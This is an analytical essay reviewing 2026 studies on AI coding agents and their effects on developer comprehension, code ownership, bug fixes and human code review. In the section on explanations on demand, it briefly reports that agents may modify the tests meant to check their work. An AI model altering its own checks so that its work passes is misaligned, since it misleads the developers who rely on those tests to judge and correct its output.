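Several experiments since 2026 have tested understanding directly. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published one in January. It recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had to build two features with Trio. Half wrote the code by hand, and the other half had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could produce the correct code on request. They then took a quiz, which they had known was coming. The AI group averaged 50% and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group built the features about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

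Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who delegated all the work averaged 39%, and four who relied on the AI to debug their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who had the AI generate the code and then asked it questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are very small, and the participants chose their own way of working, so the more able or curious ones may have asked more questions.

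*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested whether people could repair their own program after losing access to AI. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses with no professional experience of React, a framework for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling app. One group worked by hand, another used AI freely, and a third used AI but had to pass an "explanation gate" before adding generated code. To pass, they had to explain the code's logic, and a second AI model rejected explanations that merely restated what the code did.

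The experimenter then turned off the AI and put a fault into each app. The page showed a student as enrolled in a course even if the server had not saved the enrolment, and the course then vanished when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

| | By hand | Free use of AI | AI with explanation gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the app | 65% | 92% | 89% |
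| Average time to build it | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The comparison with the group that worked by hand is not quite fair, because on average they had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out and so probably had less code to search. The two AI groups are easier to compare, since their apps were about equally good. But at the gate, participants had to explain how the code handled "state updates", and the fault was in a state update. Many of those who repaired it said that the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. The experiment therefore shows that people remember what they have had to explain, but it is weaker evidence that the gate gave them a broad understanding of the app.

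Sankaranarayanan also calculates each group's epistemic debt by subtracting the percentage who repaired the fault from the average app score, which gives 69.3 points for free use of AI and 27.6 with the gate. The subtraction mixes a score for an app with a success rate among people, so these numbers have no clear meaning beyond their order.

In the experiment reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files, and the other half used a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code. The agent users did the initial task better and faster. But when asked twelve questions about their own code, with only the snippets in the questions to look at, they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower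 than the chatbot users, a large effect.

Some of these questions tested memory, for instance which of two equivalent snippets was in the student's code. The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which are the closest to Naur's idea of a theory. In a second task, all the students had to add features without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, but worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code the agent users had started with.

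Oertel and colleagues compared generated code with code that participants had never seen. They asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model, and to read the description of a third. The participants didn't know a comprehension test would follow. The researchers then planted errors in both methods and in a ready-made solution to the third task.

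| | Written by hand | Generated with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |

Generating the code saved about ten minutes on average, and looking for errors in it took 30 seconds longer than in the handwritten code, so generation was well worthwhile for a single method. One participant described checking the generated code as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self". The extra time spent looking for errors may grow with the size of the program, as some participants expected, but the experiment did not test this.

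Oertel and colleagues also summarize two smaller studies with less clear results. In one, 15 participants who worked on an existing code base with GitHub Copilot did the task better but understood the code no better. In the other, which had 21 participants, those who used AI and those who didn't showed no major difference in comprehension, although the ones who let the AI direct the work struggled to explain it or apply it elsewhere.

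Studies consistently find that people understand code less well when they delegate the writing than when they write it themselves. The size of the effect on a working team is unknown. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies of learning are small and mostly involve students and novices, while usage data from skilled workers doesn't show what they are learning. The studies also tested understanding within minutes or hours of the task. A professional who works with the same system for a year may catch up, or may fall further behind as agents add more code than she can read. *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering* (2026) still lists as an open question whether AI spreads knowledge through a team or only lets people work in systems they don't deeply understand.

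### Whether better records could help

These experiments partly contradict Wheeler. Participants in the Java experiment did much better with code they had generated than with code they had never seen, and found errors in about half the time. They should have done equally badly with both if merging generated code showed nothing about understanding. The authorship record is still a worse guide to who understands the code than it used to be, and the result may apply only to people who prompted for one method and checked it minutes earlier.

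Records of how people work with AI seem to be more informative. Among the 27 agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study, those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. In Sankaranarayanan's group with free use of AI, the six who repaired the fault had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations while building, while the rest had averaged 0.4. Wheeler lists interaction time among the weights that can't help, but a log of such behaviour could probably recover some of the lost signal.

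The log would be a fragile measure of understanding. The students who accepted changes one file at a time had also scored higher on a test of background knowledge, so the log may partly reflect skill they already had. An agent that works unattended overnight leaves no interaction to record. If a company judged its staff by the log, they could click through each file without reading it, though Wheeler admits that people could game a comprehension test too.

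Review records are also hard to interpret because the developer who started an agent is often the only person who reviews its code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests in public GitHub projects were examined only by that developer. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author checking her own work. Even a record of independent review doesn't establish that anyone else understood the code, since reviewers may approve changes they don't understand.

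Wheeler predicts that some systems written largely by agents will have a healthy truck factor but few people who understand them. When something new goes wrong in these systems, Wheeler expects longer repairs, more failed first fixes and more cases passed on to somebody else. Wheeler also expects a measure of comprehension to predict these failures better than the truck factor, which won't predict them at all. Testing this could settle the matter, but Wheeler says nobody can run this test yet because there is no way to measure comprehension across a whole system and team.

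Researchers could run half of this test now. Wheeler would concede if the truck factor predicted how well teams resolve incidents on agent-written systems as well as it did before agents. This requires only version histories and incident records. But researchers would first need to know how well the truck factor predicted incident resolution on human-written systems, and Avelino and colleagues validated it by asking developers for their opinion. If it never predicted incident resolution, its failure to do so now would be little evidence about the effect of agents. Researchers would also have to account for the difficulty of the systems, which already made the studies of congruence hard to interpret.

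### Explanations on demand

One good reply to worries about comprehension debt is that companies have always run programs that nobody there understood, and the programs Naur called dead went on producing useful results. An agent can now read such a program and explain it to anyone who asks, unlike a colleague who left years ago. On this view, the people on a team don't need to keep the theory of a system in their heads, just as they don't need to memorize the documentation.

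Some people go further and compare agents to compilers. Programmers stopped reading machine instructions once compilers for FORTRAN, an early programming language, could produce them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) examines a project in which reading all the source code wasn't realistic, and discusses other possible sources of human control. But it rejects the comparison, because agents have to guess what an incomplete request means, work in environments that change, and may modify the tests meant to check their work. Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because they can rely on the compiler to preserve the meaning of their code.

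Naur thought it impossible to rebuild a program's theory from the documents alone, partly because nobody can write rules for recognizing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. This is a strong objection to manuals but a weaker one to language models, which don't depend on people writing such rules. Naur's other point, that the theory also covers how the program fits into the world around it, still holds, because some of the facts involved, like Chen's, are not in the repository.

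Suppose Ana's agent has switched the shop's prices to cents, and on the last day of the month Chen's report shows sales a hundred times too high. Another agent could probably trace the error to Ana's change within minutes and propose dividing by 100, which would fix the report. But Chen would also realize that the finance department may already have copied the wrong total, and he would phone them. If Chen has left and nobody else knows that finance copies the total, the wrong figure could go into the accounts even though the incident is marked as solved.

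An agent can point out that Ben's payment file rounds an amount twice, but it can only guess why unless somebody recorded the reason. Storey notes that intent is hard to recover later, and sometimes impossible.

Someone must also judge whether the agent's explanation is right. In Naur's first case, the original compiler programmers could reject a bad proposal on sight, while the second group had all the documents and still produced plausible changes that damaged the design. An agent that has only the repository is in the second group's position, although it can read much faster and run tests. A person without the theory may struggle to notice when the agent is wrong. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who adopted AI output with little scrutiny became more confident even when the output was wrong.

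None of the experiments above settles how much this matters in an incident. Sankaranarayanan's repair task comes closest, but participants had to do it without the AI, which a real team would normally have. A better test would put faults into a system that a team has maintained for some time, and compare how well its maintainers and equally skilled newcomers repair them, each with and without an agent. Some of the faults should depend on facts outside the repository. If newcomers with an agent did as well as maintainers on every kind of fault, the case for keeping someone who holds the theory would be much weaker, at least for repairs.

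An explanation on demand is probably good enough already for faults whose cause and remedy are both in the code, and it may be faster than waking the maintainer. For other faults, it seems a poor substitute for someone who knows who depends on the system and why it is the way it is. Explanations can help someone gain that knowledge if she asks for them while the code is new, as the two highest scorers in Anthropic's experiment did. Storey warns against having AI write documentation that the team never uses to build its own understanding, because it makes gaps in that understanding harder to notice.

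Naur's advice to start again when nobody understands a system any more also takes less work to follow than it did in 1985. Storey suggests that a team could rebuild its understanding by having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or a different design. This can only work if people make the design decisions and argue about them. If the agent makes the decisions, the team will have a second program that nobody understands.

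## Who owns and repairs code written by agents

Somebody has to look after a program whether or not anyone on the team can explain it. Programmers call this person its owner, but use the word in at least three ways. The owner may be the person who made most of the changes, the person who feels responsible for the code, or the person the organization has named as the contact. *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (Suomi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 28 definitions of ownership in software research and focused mainly on the history of changes.

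Suomi and colleagues found it hard to imagine a developer creating a large part of a system without feeling that it was hers. But Ana could easily have an agent write the shop's payment file under her name and feel no attachment to it, while Ben is still listed as the person to call.

### Contributors and bugs before agents

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) compared ownership with failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7. The earlier Vista study had looked for owners on the organization chart, but this one measured each developer's share of the changes to each binary and counted anyone below 5% as a minor contributor. Binaries with more minor contributors had more failures, both before and after release. Binaries whose top contributor had made a larger share of the changes had fewer failures, though this relationship was weaker. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues'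 summary, the number of minor contributors was more closely related to failures than a binary's size, churn or complexity.

The usual explanation is that people who rarely touch a component don't know it well and are more likely to break it. The minor contributors to a Windows component were often major contributors to a related one, so they were probably making changes that their own work needed.

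Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, repeated the study on Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They looked at individual files and folders because a manager can do little about the ownership of a whole binary. Most files had one main contributor. Files in which nobody had made more than half of the changes had on average six times as many bugs as the others. Part of that gap may reflect activity, since a file that many people edit probably also changes more often. But a model that used ownership was far better at identifying files and folders with bugs than one that used only the number of edits. Buggy files also attract people to fix them, so the researchers left out bug fixes when counting who had changed a file. Including them gave similar results.

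The evidence that ownership measures predict bugs is weaker in open source. In *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015) studied seven projects, including Rails, jQuery and Jenkins, and identified the bug fixes by hand. Modules with more minor contributors had more bugs in all seven projects, but the number of minor contributors was almost identical to the total number of developers, so it added nothing to a headcount. When they compared several measures at once, the best predictor in every project was the module's size, the number of changes or the number of developers. The top contributor's share made a negligible improvement to the prediction in five of the seven.

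The difference may come from who the minor contributors are. Most Windows developers were major contributors to something, whereas 50% to 79% of the developers in the open-source projects were minor contributors to everything they worked on. Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, had also found that the strength of the relationship differed between Windows Vista, Eclipse and Firefox. Suomi and colleagues describe two studies that contradict this relationship. One, a replication, found no effect of minor contributors. The other, a study of individual lines, found that faulty code was more often written by a single developer. It also found that experience with the particular file mattered more than general experience, which supports the explanation based on knowledge.

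Ownership measures can help find risky code, at least at companies like Microsoft, but they don't show that giving a file one main author would prevent bugs.

### An agent as the main contributor

The invented figures below show how agents affect these measures. The shop's order file has had 50 changes, and agents then make another 150. In one case the agents commit from their own account, and in the other they commit under the developers' names, with 50 changes under each name.

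| | People only | Agent's own account | Developers' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 90 (45%) |
| Ben | 9 (18%) | 9 (4.5%) | 59 (29.5%) |
| Chen | 1 (2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 51 (25.5%) |
| Agent | none | 150 (75%) | none |
| Minor contributors | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest share | 80% | 75% | 45% |

If the agent commits under its own account, it is a strong owner by Bird and colleagues' definition, and the top ownership share hardly changes. Ben becomes a minor contributor, although he has forgotten nothing about the code. If the agent's commits carry the developers' names, Chen rises from minor to major contributor, although he may have read none of the new code, and the file has no minor contributors left.

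The knowledge-based explanation doesn't fit either case. An agent that has changed a file 150 times remembers none of those changes, but it can read the whole file before each edit, which a visiting Windows developer in a hurry may not have done. The old results don't show whether an agent behaves more like a major or a minor contributor, so researchers have to count bugs again in code that agents have edited.

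### Who fixes what agents merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 6,774 merged agent-authored pull requests from 891 GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. The pull requests come from the AIDev dataset and date from December 2024 to July 2025. The researchers compared them with 5,044 merged human pull requests from the same projects.

The researchers first looked for possible fixes. A later pull request qualified if it merged within 30 days, was labeled a bug fix and changed at least one of the same files, not counting files such as changelogs that almost every change touches. This test is loose because two changes to one file can be unrelated. Two of the researchers therefore read 50 pairs of pull requests and judged whether the later one repaired something the earlier one had broken or left incomplete. They agreed on 45. A language model then judged the remaining 4,716 pairs. One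 researcher rechecked a sample and confirmed 54 of the 60 pairs in it that the model had called fixes.

Of the agents' merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a possible fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. The fair comparison with people uses the period for which both sets of data are complete:

| | Merges | With a verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,012 | 74 (3.68%) |
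| People | 4,063 | 95 (2.34%) |

Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's. Because fixes were rare, this means agents' merges were about 1.62 times as likely to need one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be small or more than twofold. Agents had about 13 more fixes per thousand merges than people did, which a manager could reasonably accept if agents save enough time.

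These rates include only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed within a month. They also leave out fixes made in other files or as part of a larger change. The comparison adjusts for the project but not for task difficulty, and people may have given agents easier or harder work than they did themselves. The agents are from 2025. Popular open-source projects may also have more users who report bugs than a company's internal software does.

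Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found a similar result using later data and a different method. They tracked every line that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the people's. After adjusting for project and file type, they found that the bug-fix rate was 51% higher for agents' lines (confidence interval 6% to 116%).

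### Why "the same agent" is not the same developer

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also recorded who opened 263 verified fixes to agents' merges. The same agent opened 69.6% of them, a person 27.4% and another agent 3.0%. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own merges, but Codex opened only 59%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to people's merges. The researchers conclude that agents largely finish their own job.

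But "the same agent" here means the same product. Copilot could cause a bug in May and fix it in June, in separate sessions started by different developers. The figure for people counts a fix by any person, so it is no better as a comparison. Studies from before agents found that individual developers fixed roughly half of their own bugs.

The record also doesn't show who noticed the fault. A user may have reported it, and a maintainer may have found the cause and assigned the issue to Copilot. The agent would have made the repair, but the maintainer would have done what people usually expect of an owner. The commits suggest, however, that agents wrote most of the repairs they opened. Excluding Codex, which seldom marks its commits, 76.4% of these fixes contained only commits by agents.

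The 69.6% is probably too high as well, because the data on human pull requests end on 28 June 2025, while the agents' continue until 30 July. If an agent's change merged in mid-June and was fixed in July, the study would count the fix only if an agent made it. More than half of the agent merges in this part of the study came late enough to be affected. The human data may also be incomplete before June, because 5,044 merges in half a year is fewer than six per project. If so, the study missed some fixes by people throughout, and since people fix most of their own merges, it may also have overstated the gap between agents and people. Missing data probably does not explain the whole gap, because Xia and Miller collected all the commits in their projects and found a similar result.

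### Why people still make most of the later changes

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this. They took 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular projects, and 508 that people had created in the same projects and period. They collected every later commit to these files up to the end of January 2026, which gave each file at least six months of history. People made 83.2% of the 1,543 commits to the agents' files and 93.0% of the commits to the files that people had created.

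| | What the researchers counted | Period | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests that fixed a merged agent change | 30 days | 73% |
| Xia and Miller | Bug fixes to lines that agents wrote | Up to 13 months | Close to half |
| Sawada and colleagues | All later commits to files that agents created | At least 6 months | 17% |

These results are compatible largely because most maintenance isn't bug fixing. Of the 1,543 commits Sawada and colleagues studied, only 181 were fixes. New features were the largest group, with 336, followed by tidying the code. If agents had made 70% of the fixes, that would be about 127 commits, fewer than the 259 they made in total. So agents could have made most of the fixes while people did most of the other maintenance, but this is unproven because Sawada and colleagues don't break down the fixes by author.

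The researchers also identified agents differently. Sawada and colleagues counted a commit as an agent's only if it came from one of four agent accounts. If a developer ran Codex on her own computer and committed the result under her name, they counted her as the author. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues identified the agent from the pull request it had opened, which captures more of this work. The 83.2% is therefore likely too high, just as the 69.6% is. Sawada and colleagues also excluded Codex's files, but this does not explain the gap, because without Codex the same agent would still have opened about 79% of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' fixes.

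The studies disagree more seriously about how much repair agents' code needs. In Sawada and colleagues' sample, people's files had 284 fixes and agents' files had 181. Agents' files also had about half as many commits of any kind in the first month. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) likewise found that people's lines were modified more often than agents' lines in 201 projects.

Agents' code can change less overall and still need more repairs, but that can't explain why it would get fewer fixes. Sawada and colleagues looked only at new files and did not adjust for the files' purpose. They suggest that developers may keep agents away from critical files, that some of the files may be little used, or that developers avoid code they find difficult to understand. Xia and Miller's line-by-line comparison, which adjusts for the type of file, is better evidence. People's code did better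 in that comparison, but only on average, and the results varied widely between projects.

Xia and Miller also found that agents' code creates work for people. When agents had written 10 percentage points more of a project's code, the odds that a person's commit in the following month would be a correction were 8.6% higher. Part of a maintainer's work in such a project is correcting code that neither she nor a colleague wrote.

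### Feeling responsible

Developers may be more likely to go back and fix problems in code they regard as their own. In a survey cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the main reason developers gave for fixing technical debt in their own code was a sense of responsibility for it. Psychologists trace feelings of ownership to controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and putting effort into it, all of which agents can reduce.

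*Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) had each participant program with an AI assistant at three levels of autonomy: giving minimal help, making substantial suggestions and writing the complete code. With each increase in autonomy, participants felt less that the code was theirs. Their sense that it expressed something of themselves dropped sharply only when the assistant wrote everything. They felt less responsible for the code even when the assistant only made substantial suggestions, and when it wrote everything, they attributed the code and responsibility for it mainly to the AI.

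In *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026), the 30 participants' willingness to accept accountability for a system in production stayed about the same, even for code they didn't regard as theirs. Employees answer for such code all the time. The finding is weaker as a prediction, because the participants were describing what they would accept and nothing had failed. Camargo points out that researchers would need evidence from after a failure to know whether people attribute code differently then.

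In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 80.8% for students who had worked without AI but could use Google.

The decline in developers' attachment to their code may not be all bad. Bartsch, Lother and colleagues (2024) found in *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers’ Perceived Code Accountability* that developers on open-source AI projects who felt more accountable for their code wrote better code, but that the feeling also discouraged people from taking part. Someone less attached to a file may also be more willing to let others improve it. But a company would be unwise to rely on attachment to bring anyone back to an agent's code, so it has to assign someone to maintain it.

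### Named owners when the author is an agent

Some projects have always named owners for their code, but by different rules. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, a module's owner had to review and approve every change to it. At Mono, an open-source version of Microsoft's .NET, whoever wrote a piece of code automatically became its owner, and others had to discuss further changes with that person. Mozilla's rule still works when an agent writes the code, but under Mono's rule the owner would be the agent or whoever happened to start it.

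GitHub projects can name the owners of their code in a file called CODEOWNERS. Each line pairs a set of files with the people or teams who look after them. When a pull request changes one of those files, GitHub asks the owners for a review, and a project can block the merge until an owner approves. The same rules apply whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

If Ana's agent edits the order, payment and report files to switch the shop's prices to cents, GitHub notifies Ben and Chen. This gives them back the reason to talk that the agent had removed, and Chen can mention the finance department. But if the agent changes only the order file, GitHub notifies only that file's owner, and Chen gets no warning before his report goes wrong. A code-owner file records who looks after each file but not which files depend on each other, so it is least useful for the latent dependencies that caused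 trouble at Lucent.

The names in the code-owner file also go out of date, because the file doesn't update automatically when somebody leaves. An agent can edit it like any other file unless the project lists an owner for it.

Even before coding agents, developers owned code they hadn't written. In six releases of Qt and OpenStack, two large open-source systems, between 67% and 86% of the developers active on a module reviewed its changes but wrote none of them, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Code Ownership Revisited* (2016). The Office teams at Microsoft discouraged strong individual ownership. Engineers worked on many files, and an expert on the area had to know about each change and approve it. When Greiler and colleagues interviewed them, the engineers were worried about files that unexpectedly had several people working on them, but not about files they knew were shared.

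A company that uses agents could therefore compare the named owners of its files with the history of changes, and look for files whose owner has neither made nor directed much of the work. Suomi and colleagues describe a study that found technical debt accumulating faster in components when the team that owned them was not the main contributor. Ben may be in a better position than those teams if he directs the agent that edits his payment file, but if everybody's agents edit it, his position is much the same as theirs.

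*Owning Code in the Age of AI*, a 2026 Mozilla.ai blog post, proposes defining ownership as stewardship. An engineer owns a system if she understands how it behaves, monitors it, responds when it breaks and improves it over time, whoever wrote the code. This is a sensible job description and resembles what operations engineers already do, but an engineer who knows only a system's behaviour can't improve its design for long.

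Camargo's example shows why responsibilities need to be explicit. A model writes an expression that divides by zero, a developer approves it without paying close attention, and a student can't enrol. Someone should have caught the fault, and someone else may have to get enrolment working again. Camargo argues that calling the code a joint creation leaves these duties unassigned. A code-owner file assigns only the review before the merge. The person to call at night is usually on a separate list, and a company can have an excellent code-owner file but nobody on that list who knows the system.

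### When the model is withdrawn

AI companies withdraw old models as they release new ones. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ask what happens to a component after the model that wrote and repaired it is withdrawn. They have no data on this, and it seems nobody has studied it.

A team may lose less knowledge when a model is replaced than when a developer leaves, because the model had no memories of working there. The new model can read the same code, tests and instruction files, and will probably understand them better.

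Withdrawing a model does change some things. A team may have adjusted its instruction files over months to suit one model's habits, and another model may follow them differently. After a failure, an investigator can't run the old model to see whether it repeats the mistake, unless the company used a model with downloadable weights and kept a copy. Every component that the model maintained also loses its maintainer on the same day, whereas developers usually leave one at a time. Switching to another company's agent should solve most of these problems, if one is available at an acceptable price.

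Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' more serious worry is about people. In Rigby and colleagues' research on staff turnover, developers could take over abandoned code because they had built up experience while its owner was still there. When an agent writes a change and then repairs it, no person learns from the repair or gains the experience needed to take over. Withdrawing the model would reveal a gap that already existed.

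Model withdrawals could help researchers test this, because companies choose the dates for reasons unrelated to any one project. Researchers could compare repair times before and after a model was withdrawn, in projects where people had stayed involved and in projects where they had not. They would need to separate the effect of losing the old model from the effect of getting a better one. They would also need to know which model made each change, but most current data record only the product. Products switch models without changing their names, so some fixes counted as the same agent's in 2025 may have come from a different model.

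A company could ask Ben to fix the next few bugs in the payment file himself, using an agent only to answer questions, without waiting for that research. If he can fix them, losing access to a model would be an inconvenience. If he can't, the company already depends on whatever agent is available, and colleagues who find his name in the code-owner file will know whom to call but not whether he can help.

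## Whether human reviewers still catch errors

GitHub can request Ben's review of every change to the shop's payment file, but a review prevents a fault only if he notices it. Reviewers also missed faults when people wrote all the code, so a fair test compares what reviewers catch now with what they caught then.

### What review found before agents

Code review started as a formal meeting. In 1976 Michael Fagan described an inspection process with assigned roles and a moderator. He reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). Later researchers found that reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone, and that teams without a meeting found about as many. Open-source projects began reviewing changes by email, and sites like GitHub then moved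 reviews onto the pull request page.

This lighter kind of review is less about bugs than the people doing it expect. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. Developers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but fewer comments concerned defects than that would suggest. Reviews also spread knowledge, made teams more aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that, also at Microsoft, only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, and fewer still to one that should have blocked the change.

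As the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* argues, that number doesn't support the paper's title. Suppose a change contains three bugs and the reviewer leaves twenty comments, including one about each bug. Only 15% of her comments concern bugs, yet she caught all three. If she had left three comments, only one of them about a bug, the share would be 33%, but she would have missed two bugs. Measuring how well reviewers catch bugs requires knowing how many bugs there were, which a record of comments doesn't show.

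Comparing components avoids the problem, because the bugs that reviewers missed turn up later. McIntosh and colleagues compared components in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, in a study that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Components whose reviews had little participation had more defects after release. Low participation may not be the cause, since a component that nobody discusses may be neglected in other ways too. The comparison is still better evidence that review prevents failures than any count of comments.

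### How review carries knowledge between teams

When Ben reviews Ana's change to his payment file, he learns that the shop is moving from dollars to cents, and he can tell her that the payment provider expects dollars. Most other conversations between teams start only if somebody suspects a problem, but neither Ben nor Ana had to. The Lucent board that approved changes largely lacked this advantage, because almost nobody on it came from the second site.

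Review also makes authors explain their changes. Kamalı and colleagues describe missing background on a change, such as the reason for it, as reviewers' main difficulty. A reviewer without that background has to ask for it, and the answer stays on the pull request page for anyone who works on the file later.

Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) treat code review as a communication network as well as a quality check in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*. They surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank. The developers spent a median of about three hours a week on review. Over the next five years, 47% expected this to grow and 23% expected it to shrink. Several expected to read much more code and write less.

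An agent can answer a reviewer's questions too, but only the reviewer will learn from the exchange. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of review from 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and one of its main claims is that this kind of mutual learning is lost. One of their sources wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". The theory also predicts a vicious circle, in which shallow reviews leave people with less understanding of the code and so less able to review the next change. Agarwal and colleagues say they collected these claims from practitioners and did not test them.

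### How much agent code people review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in the detailed part of AIDev. It found that 61.4% had no recorded review by either a person or an AI tool. About another 23% had been reviewed only by AI tools, so 84% had no recorded review by a person. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues mistakenly cite 61.4% as the share without human review.

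Agarwal and colleagues found a very different pattern in merged pull requests from 2,860 projects, using data up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, the share without review had fallen to about 12%, slightly lower than for pull requests written by people.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
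| Duma and colleagues: no human review, projects with both kinds, up to mid-2025 | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: merged without human review, mid-2025 | Over 50% | About 14% |
| The same, February 2026 | About 12% | About 14% |
| The same, average project, May 2025 to February 2026 | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Merged without review by anyone except the author, or the developer who started the agent, average project, same period | 74.6% | 52.0% |

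The figures for people range from 14% to 69% for the same practice, which shows how much they depend on the counting method. Duma and colleagues include pull requests that nobody merged, and they treat one without comments as unreviewed even if somebody silently approved it. Agarwal and colleagues count only merges. Their 2025 gap between agents and people is large when they pool all the merges but nearly disappears in the average project, probably because a few busy projects can dominate the pooled result.

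The fall over time seems real, though. AIDev ends in the summer of 2025, when the pooled rate was still high, so the two studies don't contradict each other about the trend. Projects also seem to choose which changes to merge without human review. Over the whole period, they merged 69% of agents' test changes this way but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

The last row of the table matters most for knowledge between teams. Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even if the only person in the discussion is the developer who started the agent. Excluding these as well as the unreviewed ones leaves about 25% of agents' merged pull requests, and 48% of people's, in which a second person took part. So the 12% unreviewed in February 2026 doesn't mean that the other 88% of agents' changes reached a colleague.

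A recorded review can also include very little evaluation of the code. In the projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's changes. The remaining comments include thanks and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which the researchers could not reliably separate from real criticism.

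Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent-authored pull requests, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. In 79.1% they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or edited the code, and a few other cases were unclear. Reviewers had done one or the other in 15.4%, usually to add missing tests or to follow the project's conventions. They had done so in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests but only one of Codex's 167. The code merged without objections may simply have been right, but the pull request records aren't enough to tell.

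### Approving more and commenting less

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether individual reviewers become less careful as they get used to agents. They studied 11,429 reviews by the 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests, over about seven months to July 2025. They ordered the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into ten groups.

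| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

The rise of 14.5 percentage points in approvals may partly reflect which reviewers are in each group. Only people who reviewed a great many changes can appear among reviews with a high count, and they may have been more lenient from the start. Yu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of each reviewer's own history, which avoids this problem. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. This shift is smaller, but it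 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Reviewers became more lenient toward agents' changes but not toward people's. Yu and colleagues compared the agents' reviews with 11,415 reviews of people's pull requests in the same projects. The approval rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% by July, while the rate for people's changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% by June. These are monthly totals, and too few reviewers had enough data to compare them individually.

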